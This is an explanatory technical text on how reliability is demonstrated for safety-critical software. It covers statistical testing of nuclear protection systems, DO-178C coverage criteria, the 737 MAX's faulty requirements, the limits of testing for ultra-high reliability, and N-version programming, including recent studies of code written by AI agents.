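Testers can use random tests to estimate a system's reliability. Let p be the probability that the system fails on a demand. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n.

Now suppose that p is exactly at the limit the regulator will tolerate. The tester wants such a system to have little chance of passing every test. If α is the largest acceptable chance, the tester needs

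(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p), the divisor, is negative. A system worse than the limit has an even smaller chance of passing, so the rule covers it too.

For p = 10^-3 and 99% confidence, α is 0.01. The formula gives 4,602.9, so the tester needs 4,603 demands without a failure. When p is small, 4.6/p is a good approximation for 99% confidence. The table also gives the running time on one test rig if each simulated demand takes ten minutes.

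| Largest tolerable probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Time at ten minutes a test |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 459 | 3 days |
| 10^-3 | 4,603 | 32 days |
| 10^-4 | 46,050 | 320 days |
| 10^-5 | 460,515 | Almost 9 years |

Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of tests needed, but claiming a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many.

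In *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a study for the Finnish nuclear regulator, Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997) derive the same formula and warn against misreading it. The 99% means that a system at or beyond the limit would have at most a 1% chance of passing, not that a system that passes has a 99% chance of being good enough.

To get a probability that the system itself is good enough, a tester has to start with a belief about p and update it with the test results. This is called Bayesian inference. If every value of p seems equally likely at the start, the required number of tests is 4,602, almost the same as before. A tester who can justify a more favourable starting belief may need fewer.

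### What the calculation assumes

The demands used in testing must resemble real ones. Suppose the system fails in 1% of small pipe breaks and never otherwise. If small breaks make up half of real demands, the system's failure probability is 0.5%, five times the limit of 10^-3. But if they make up only 5% of the tests, each test has a 0.05% chance of exposing the fault. The system would then have about a 10% chance of passing all 4,603 tests, instead of practically none.

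Realistic demands are hard to construct for a reactor because serious accidents are too rare to provide many examples. Engineers have to decide how often a simulated pipe should break, how large the hole should be, and how quickly the pressure should fall. An error in any of these choices affects the result, however many tests they run.

The tests must also be independent. If a system stores information, one test can affect the next, so the tester has to reset the system between tests or make each test long enough to include the relevant history. Running the same pipe-break test 4,603 times would nominally satisfy the formula but provide little more information than running it once.

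The calculation also assumes a perfect oracle, one that always judges correctly whether an output is right. At this scale the tester needs a second program to predict the right outputs and compare them automatically. If that program misses half of the failures, a system whose failure rate is right at the limit has about a 10% chance of passing instead of 1%. The program can also raise false alarms when its prediction is wrong, and engineers have to investigate each one.

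Korhonen and colleagues think that if the software follows a specification that is wrong, the tester should probably count this as a failure, since the error casts doubt on how the developers worked.

Finally, the software must not change during testing. If programmers correct a fault that the tests reveal, the result is a new program, and the repair may have made it worse. Parnas and colleagues therefore recommended in 1990 that testers start again from zero after a correction.

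Littlewood and Wright proposed a different rule in 1995, which Korhonen and colleagues also examine. Under this rule, testers keep the earlier results but count the failure against the system, even though the programmers have corrected the fault. One failure raises the total from 4,602 tests to 6,635, and a second raises it to 8,402. If the first failure comes on test 4,000, the testers need another 2,635 tests, instead of the roughly 4,600 needed if they start again. If it comes on test 10, they need another 6,625, so the rule is stricter than starting again.

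Korhonen and colleagues point out that in these numbers each new failure adds fewer tests than the one before, whereas most people would trust the software less each time and demand more. The formula does not account for the suspicion that a team that made two mistakes has probably made others. Judging that requires evidence about how the team works.

### Two kinds of evidence

British regulators require evidence about both the developers' work and the finished product. ONR calls these two parts production excellence and confidence-building in a 2008 guide for its assessors, which cites Sizewell B as a precedent.

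Production excellence concerns how the developers made the system. They must follow good standards, control quality, and have every function tested by people who did not specify or design it. If an assessor finds a weakness, the developers must compensate with extra work aimed at it, such as re-examining every module that had no proper design review.

In confidence-building, people with no connection to the supplier examine the final software. ONR wants them to use methods different from the supplier's where practicable, citing the dynamic testing and MALPAS analysis of Sizewell B's protection system as examples. The examiners must also assess the whole test programme. Independent assessors outside the operator's purchasing group need to control their own budget and be able to report to the operator's main board.

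The independent team should examine the software only after the supplier has finished its own checks. Otherwise the team would be doing part of the supplier's debugging, and its findings would be weak evidence of how many errors the supplier normally leaves behind.

If the team finds a significant number of errors, they suggest that the production process has left others. Besides having the found errors corrected, the operator has to look for similar ones elsewhere and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected software.

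Strength in one part can reduce what the regulator asks for in the other, but both have to be sound. At Darlington, the comparison of tables gave the Canadian board an independent check of the finished code, but the original development was weak and had left poor documents and software that was hard to change. The board let the station run but required the owner to rebuild the software properly.

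Even with both parts in place, ONR considered 10^-4 the best claim anyone could justify with the techniques of 2008. It suggested about 50,000 failure-free tests to demonstrate that level with 99% confidence, rounding up the figure in the table. The tests can count towards production excellence if the supplier runs them, or towards confidence-building if someone else does.

### Making statistical testing practical

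The formula was well known by then, but producing tens of thousands of realistic demands was harder. John May's group at the University of Bristol worked on this problem from 2001, mostly with nuclear industry funding. The university's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* describes simulation models that generate random plant conditions, such as accidents that develop in different ways, and methods for turning those conditions into tests.

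In one trial, the researchers ran random tests on turret-control software that engineers had already checked with standard techniques. The random tests found every fault those techniques had found, and some new ones. This is encouraging, though it is only one program. The researchers also worked out how to choose tests that meet both a reliability target and a structural coverage target.

The researchers then extended the method to smart devices, instruments such as pressure sensors that contain their own software. A new reactor uses many of them. Statistical testing works even if the buyer does not have the source code, as may be the case, because the tester only has to supply inputs and check outputs.

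An ONR inspector said the research was a major factor in the regulator's decision to recommend statistical testing, and EDF planned 50,000 statistical tests for Hinkley Point C. The university compiled this account to demonstrate the impact of its research, so it emphasises the successes. However, the inspector's statement and EDF's plan are good evidence that the method has reached practice.

More recently the group has studied running the software on simulated hardware. Many copies could then run in parallel, which would shorten the 320 days needed for a 10^-4 claim on a single rig. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* presents this as a way to break all current limits on reliability demonstrations. In its own 2017 paper, the group claims only that the approach is feasible in theory. Engineers would first have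 to show that the simulated computer behaves like the real one, including in its timing, and faster testing would not make the simulated accidents any more realistic.

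## Airliner software: coverage criteria, staged audits and the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities approve airliner software largely by checking that its developers met the objectives of DO-178C, a detailed standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard concentrates on whether software correctly implements its requirements. Other engineers, working on the whole aircraft, have to make sure that those requirements are safe. The requirements for Boeing's 737 MAX were unsafe, and 346 people died in two crashes.

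### Levels, objectives and traceability

Engineers begin by assessing the safety of the whole aircraft. For each function, such as steering or fuel supply, they consider what would happen if it stopped, went wrong or acted when it shouldn't. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) points out that a function that misbehaves is often more dangerous than one that stops. The severity of the possible effects determines the software's level.

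| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Strictest code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents safe flight and landing | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

The objective counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the coverage requirements. It covers the previous version, DO-178B, but *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes DO-178C as an update, not a rewrite.

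An objective is something the developer must achieve, such as having tests for every high-level requirement. The developer can usually choose how. At higher levels, people independent of the developers must also check more of the work. Level A adds only two objectives to those of Level B. One is the strictest coverage criterion, and the other is an extra check on any machine code that engineers cannot trace back to the source code.

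Developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and finally into code. For example, an aircraft's spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to press the wheels onto the runway. A simplified, invented requirement might be to raise them when the pilot has armed the system and the left or right main wheels are on the ground.

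Developers keep traceability records like the matrix at Hinkley Point C, but these records link each requirement to its code as well as its tests. A reviewer can also work backwards from a line of code to the requirement behind it. If no requirement exists, the line may do something that nobody intended.

The tests must come from the requirements. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that testers who work from the code tend to accept whatever it does as correct, and they cannot notice a requirement the programmer forgot.

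### Measuring how much of the code the tests reached

After running these tests, engineers measure the tests' structural coverage. A condition is a simple true-or-false item, such as "the left wheels are on the ground". A decision is a whole logical expression built from one or more conditions.

Statement coverage means that every statement in the program has run at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, adds that every condition has been both true and false, and that each has independently affected its decision. In the simplest way of showing this, the tester changes one condition, holds the others fixed and sees the outcome change. (Decision coverage and MC/DC also require the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program.)

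For the spoilers, let A mean that the left wheels are on the ground, B that the right wheels are, and C that the pilot has armed the system. The program raises the spoilers if (A or B) and C is true. Each condition can be true or false, so there are eight combinations.

| A: left wheels down | B: right wheels down | C: armed | Raise spoilers? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | Yes | 1 |
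| False | True | True | Yes | 2 |
| False | False | True | No | 3 |
| True | False | False | No | 4 |
| True | True | True | Yes | – |
| True | True | False | No | – |
| False | True | False | No | – |
| False | False | False | No | – |

Test 1 alone achieves statement coverage, because it runs the instruction that raises the spoilers. Tests 1 and 3 together achieve decision coverage. But a program that checked only the left wheels, ignoring the right wheels and the pilot's setting, would pass both tests.

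MC/DC requires all four numbered tests. Only A changes between tests 1 and 3, only B between tests 2 and 3, and only C between tests 1 and 4. The outcome changes in each pair. The program that checked only the left wheels would fail tests 2 and 4.

A decision with n inputs has 2^n combinations, while MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests. With 36 inputs, Hayhurst and colleagues calculate that trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take about 21.8 years. The minimum of 37 tests would take less than half a second.

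Such long expressions are rare. The tutorial reports a count of the logical expressions in five Level A avionics units from 1995. Only two of about 20,000 had 36 or more conditions, and more than 98% had five or fewer, so at most 32 tests would cover every combination in each of those. Most of the testing that MC/DC saves is on the few hundred longer expressions.

If the tests leave some code unexercised, engineers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may be unreachable and need removing. Rushby thinks the criterion also helps by forcing people to write detailed requirements, because tests written from requirements can reach this level of coverage only if the requirements have nearly as many branches as the code.

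### What full coverage does not prove

If the programmer had written "exactly one of A and B" instead of "A or B", the faulty program would pass all four numbered tests, and those tests would still achieve full MC/DC. The program would fail when both sets of wheels were on the ground, as they are at the end of nearly every landing. A sensible tester would include a normal landing because the requirement covers it, but the coverage figure would be 100% with or without that test.

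MC/DC also does little to catch wrong numbers. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a function that should switch on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 achieve full coverage, but they would still pass if the programmer had set the threshold almost anywhere between those values. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 would show whether the threshold is correct. Tests that fully cover the lift controller's overload check could likewise miss its ten-bit fault.

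The number of tests needed can also depend on how the programmer lays out the code. If one line stores the result of "A or B" and the next combines it with C, three tests can satisfy MC/DC for each line. Those tests may never check that the right wheels alone will raise armed spoilers.

The compiler also causes difficulty, as it did at Darlington and Sizewell B. The tutorial cites an estimate that tests that execute every source code statement may execute 75% or less of the resulting machine code. This gap is one reason for the extra check at Level A.

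Coverage also does not reveal a bad requirement. If the spoiler requirement had left out the wheels, a program with full coverage could raise the spoilers in flight.

### What the authorities check

Authorities commonly review a software project at four points, called stages of involvement. At the first, reviewers check the developer's plans. At the second, during development, they follow a sample of requirements through the design to the code. At the third, they check the tests, their results and the coverage. At the fourth, shortly before approval, they check the final records, including any unsolved problems.

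The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require all four reviews. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) dropped part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility. Under the *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), which replaced that version, FAA staff decide how many reviews a project needs, if any.

The guidelines include an optional scoring sheet for that decision. A higher score means less FAA involvement, and the maximum is 212 points. Only 42 points depend on the system and its software, including how complex and new they are. The rest depend on the company's experience and record and on the people who will do the checking. An experienced company with a complex and very novel system could therefore score nothing on those 42 points and still reach 170, above the 130 at which a Level A project moves from high to medium involvement. This is a weakness, because a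 good record on familiar systems is less informative about an unfamiliar one.

Before an official test, an inspector carries out a conformity inspection to confirm that the item under test is the one the engineers approved. For a laboratory test, the inspector checks that the right files came from the controlled library, that staff followed the approved steps to build and load the software, and that the version number and integrity check match. The test equipment must also match the approved plan.

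A second conformity inspection comes before official ground or flight tests of the aircraft. The inspector can watch the software being loaded and started, or rely on the manufacturer's loading records. As at Hinkley Point C, the inspection establishes which version the engineers tested, but not whether they chose the right tests.

FAA reviewers mainly sample the developer's records, but they may also watch software tests. The rules for ships are stricter and normally require surveyors to witness tests of the more critical systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance on witnessing tests remotely, according to its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, revised in December 2025.

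Designees do much of the checking. The FAA authorises them to act for it, but they usually work for the manufacturer. They can conduct reviews and approve software for official tests. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that designees know their company's systems better than outsiders do, and that the FAA could not supply enough staff to replace them.

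The main documents in force date from 2017. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only one, to meet the regulations. The European equivalent is EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). A company that chooses DO-178C must meet every objective for its software's level. Companies may still use their old DO-178B procedures for new software if, among other conditions, those procedures have no known deficiencies and have already produced approved software of at least the same level. EASA's older memorandum on software certification is no longer in force.

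### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. These changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack). To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots brought it back up. A faulty reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

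The official investigations did not trace either crash to a coding error in MCAS. When the reading was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, its requirements called for nose-down movement, and the software produced it. Tests based on those requirements would have passed. (Boeing did find a mistake in the separate display software. A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, although the requirements called for it on all of them.)

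Boeing made the mistake earlier, in its safety assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Boeing had tested such an activation in a simulator but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. The crews who crashed also had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings about their airspeed and altitude.

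Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. The US House transportation committee's 2020 final report gives the assumed reaction time as four seconds. It also describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

The classification mattered because, as Rushby explains, a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had classified unintended activation as catastrophic, a design that relied on one sensor would have broken this rule. Testing the same software to a higher level would not have helped, because the tests would still have checked it against the same requirements.

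Boeing had also designed MCAS at first for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far. In October 2019 a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA was too little involved and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

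The House committee went further and blamed excessive delegation and conflicts of interest, but a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective. The international review's finding matters more here because it concerns what the FAA knew about this system. Designees can supply labour and expertise, but the FAA cannot judge which decisions to keep if nobody tells it how a function has changed. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

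The FAA had cleared the aircraft to fly again the month before. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It moves the tail only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome that movement with the control column.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring some people on board. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers. On 28 November EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers in A320-family aircraft before the next flight.

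The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. On most of them, engineers only had to reload the previous version of the software, which suggests that the update had made the computer more vulnerable to corrupted data. Coverage figures would not reveal this kind of weakness, because tests can exercise every branch of a program with its data intact without showing what happens when radiation alters a stored value.

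### Why the standard seems to work

In 2011, before the 737 MAX crashes, Rushby noted that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He found this puzzling because regulators set a target for how rare failures should be, about one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic condition, but the objectives of DO-178B are about correctness. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by any particular amount.

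Some of the answers Rushby considers have little to do with the standard's contents. Investigators study accidents thoroughly, and the industry applies what they find. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly, so a standard based on past experience suits them. A few experienced companies build their systems, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with suppliers. Rushby worried that outsourcing to less experienced companies was weakening some of these protections.

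He also offers a mathematical answer, based on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use random tests to show that it is unlikely to fail. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on the developers' work to make imperfection unlikely. On this view, meeting more objectives makes the software more likely to be perfect and so less likely to fail.

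Rushby then makes a rough estimate. He takes several serious incidents as evidence that recent flight software fails about once in ten million hours, or more often. Manufacturers test complete systems and aircraft extensively, which might limit the second factor to one in 1,000. The chance that Level A software is imperfect would then be about one in 10,000. He admits to simplifications, such as treating failures per hour as failures per demand. Even so, the estimate suggests that some of the standard's good record may be due to tests for which developers take no formal credit.

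Perfection in this sense is stricter than correctness, because perfect software must meet the requirements that people should have written, not just the ones they wrote. As far as the investigations established, MCAS met its written requirements, but it was clearly not perfect. Rushby had already observed that essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

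When NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C, they found that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they also caution that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "working" would mean.

Rushby proposes, as one remedy, a run-time monitor, a simpler mechanism that checks the aircraft-level safety requirements during flight and makes other systems ignore a function that violates those requirements. The aircraft then loses the function instead of being exposed to its faults. The revised MCAS achieves a similar effect by comparing sensor readings and switching off when they disagree. But a monitor can raise false alarms, and engineers still have to decide correctly what it should check.

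## The 1993 calculations of how much testing a reliability claim needs

Aviation authorities want each catastrophic condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but they do not ask anyone to show by testing that software meets that figure. Two papers published in 1993 explain why. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long the test would take and looked for ways to shorten it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer can conclude from a long run without failures. Both pairs of researchers concluded that nobody could confirm such a figure before the software went into service.

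A target of 10^-9 failures per hour is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system failing at this rate has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### From failures per input to failures per hour

A flight-control program reads its sensors and works out new commands about ten times a second. Butler and Finelli treat each of these cycles as one input, with the same small probability p of a wrong output. If the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

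P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

When P is small, it is roughly pKt, the probability of failure per input times the number of inputs. Butler and Finelli use a maximum failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the flight has 360,000 inputs, so p can be no more than about 2.8 × 10^-15.

A system that only just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10^10 hours. Testers can shorten the wait for the first failure by running copies of the system in parallel.

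| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These times are minimums, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Under the failure-free test rule that nuclear assessors use, 99% confidence would take 4.6 times as long, or about 525 years on 10,000 machines. A requirement of 10^-9 per hour, instead of per ten-hour flight, would take a tenth of the time. Estimates of how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are safe use similar arithmetic.

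### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

Programs usually fail less often as developers find and fix bugs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it, in the hope of estimating the final version's failure rate without a long test. Butler and Finelli tried this with data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected on six programs. The figures for the first, program A1, were:

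| Bugs removed | Probability of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

A straight line fits the logarithms of these figures fairly well, and on that line each fix divides the failure probability by about four. Developers would have to remove 23 bugs to bring the probability below 2.8 × 10^-15. But the 23rd bug would appear only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

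These estimates also assume that the line stays straight, although it runs more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. Littlewood and Strigini argue that progress is likely to be slower, because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Testers of one command-and-control system had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. Adams found in IBM's records that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

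In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) considers the most recent fix a more serious problem for safety systems, even when the target is modest. A repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and the earlier trend contains no information about it. Littlewood, like Parnas, therefore favours restarting the count of tests after each repair.

### Testing faster than real time

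Engineers can also try to run each test faster than the real system would. If one test takes R hours, the expected time to the first failure is about RKt/P. The table shows the result when each test takes a tenth of a second and the requirement is still 10^-9 for ten hours.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
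| 1 a day | 16 months |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

The method therefore works for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly, including reactor protection systems. If real demands come once a year, a probability of failure on demand of 10^-4 means one failure in 10,000 years, or about 10^-8 per hour, and testers can demonstrate that reliability in 320 days on one rig.

Testing faster than real time does not help with flight control, because the aircraft needs about ten new commands a second. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems tend to do more computing for each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Combining fast tests with a growth model did not make the approach practical either. For a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, they estimated that finding the last bug in program A1 would take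 42 years.

### Voting among separately written programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10^-12. At one input a second, that is about 10^-8 failures per hour, although testers only had to establish a failure rate of 10^-6 per input for each version.

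That gain depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Without independence, Butler and Finelli could only bound the hourly failure probability between zero and about 10^-2. A three-version system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so to meet 10^-9 per hour, each pair must fail together no more often than that. Measuring how often pairs fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

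A shorter test can be badly misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested for a century would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate several hundred times too low.

Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

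The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But as many as eight failed together on some inputs, and joint failures were so common that the experimenters rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, at the 99% confidence level.

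*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* shows that voting still helped, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0000015. Critics led by Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, blamed casual programming and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those with published failure rates in the critics' own experiments. They also noted that a NASA team that included one of the critics had tested 20 versions from four universities and had also rejected independence.

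Programs written separately can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard ones and on no others. Each program then fails once in 2,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 4 million inputs, but they actually do so once in 4,000.

AI has made extra versions of a program easier to produce, but they still don't fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Taking a majority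 vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the failures came from one poor program, which any two good ones could outvote. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced the count only from 429 to 419.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

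### What a run without failures can show

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem as a question about belief. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and it has just run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability of such a run is e^(−λt₀), so a long run makes high failure rates less credible. If the observer began by treating every rate as equally likely, the chance of surviving another t hours is

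P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of survival is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving another ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. An observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure before expecting an even chance that it would survive another billion.

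The starting belief is arbitrary, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic. Other ways of representing ignorance give somewhat different figures, but the differences are too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how confident an observer must be at the start to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million more. In one of their examples, the observer must believe before the test that the system has a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the starting belief.

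### Where strong prior evidence could come from

One candidate is the development method's record. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Success means reaching the extreme reliability target, which few projects could have confirmed. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two projects are.

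Engineers can also calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, which works well for worn bearings and failed circuits. For software, the calculation usually assumes that the parts interact as the designer intended, but mistakes are often in those interactions. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error. But people make mistakes, proof tools can have bugs, and a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

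The remaining option is to change a trusted product in small steps and leave each version in service long enough to build up a record. Littlewood and Strigini favour this where possible, but they note that in some large systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. They expect all these kinds of evidence combined to support somewhat stronger claims, but not dramatically stronger ones.

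Extremely reliable software may still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers knew this only from years of service. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise designers to avoid needing such reliability from software. For example, according to Littlewood, assessors of Sizewell B's primary protection system decided that the evidence supported 10^-3 but not the 10^-4 originally required, and a second look at the plant's safety case showed that 10^-3 was enough.

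### Faster computers

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid about twenty years later. Requirements had become even stricter. The protection system proposed for the UK EPR, the reactor design used at Hinkley Point C, needed a probability of failure on demand of 10^-9, compared with 10^-7 for Sizewell B's primary and secondary systems combined.

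They did accept that cheap computing had changed the calculation. If a small program takes a microsecond to process and check each input, ten thousand processors could run enough inputs in about two days to give 99% confidence that it meets Butler and Finelli's requirement. But this assumes independent inputs, whereas a real controller's inputs depend on how the aircraft has just moved, and simulating that movement realistically takes much longer.

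More computing also cannot compensate for a faulty simulator or test oracle, so faster machines move the limit only as far as engineers can trust the test equipment. If there is even one chance in 1,000 that the oracle accepts a dangerous output as correct, that doubt matters far more than another billion tests. Littlewood and Strigini denied others' claims that they had set a universal limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5. They held that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

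### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying two probabilities is justified. They consider a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. Channel A is complex and fails on a fraction p_A of demands. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail, and p_B is the probability that it is not perfect.

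The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Even if an imperfect B fails every time A does, which is the worst case and the one Littlewood and Rushby assume, the system's probability of failure is at most p_A × p_B, or 10^-6 if both are 10^-3. The two can be multiplied because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand, so once both probabilities are known, A's failure is no evidence about it. With two ordinary channels, A's failure suggests that the demand is a hard one, which makes B more likely to fail too.

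In practice, an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and one misunderstood requirement could spoil both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such shared mistakes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 10^-5 for C, in line with the limits that British assessors place on claims about shared faults. The total is then about 1.1 × 10^-5. Making each channel ten times better would reduce it only to about 1.0 × 10^-5. The argument therefore improves on the usual limit of 10^-4 for a single computerised system by roughly a factor of ten, and further improvement depends on reducing C.

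The value of p_B is also a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think thorough formal verification could justify 10^-3 or 10^-4. They attribute most of the doubt to errors in the formal specification and gaps between the verified model and the running code. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to check whether 10^-3 is realistic.

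An airliner in flight has no equivalent of shutting down, so for aircraft Littlewood and Rushby replace channel B with a run-time monitor. The same multiplication applies to failures that the monitor misses, but its false alarms can be dangerous. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were recovering from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled so rapidly that a monitor classified the motion as physically implausible. Working as specified, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments.

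### Using only the beliefs an assessor can defend

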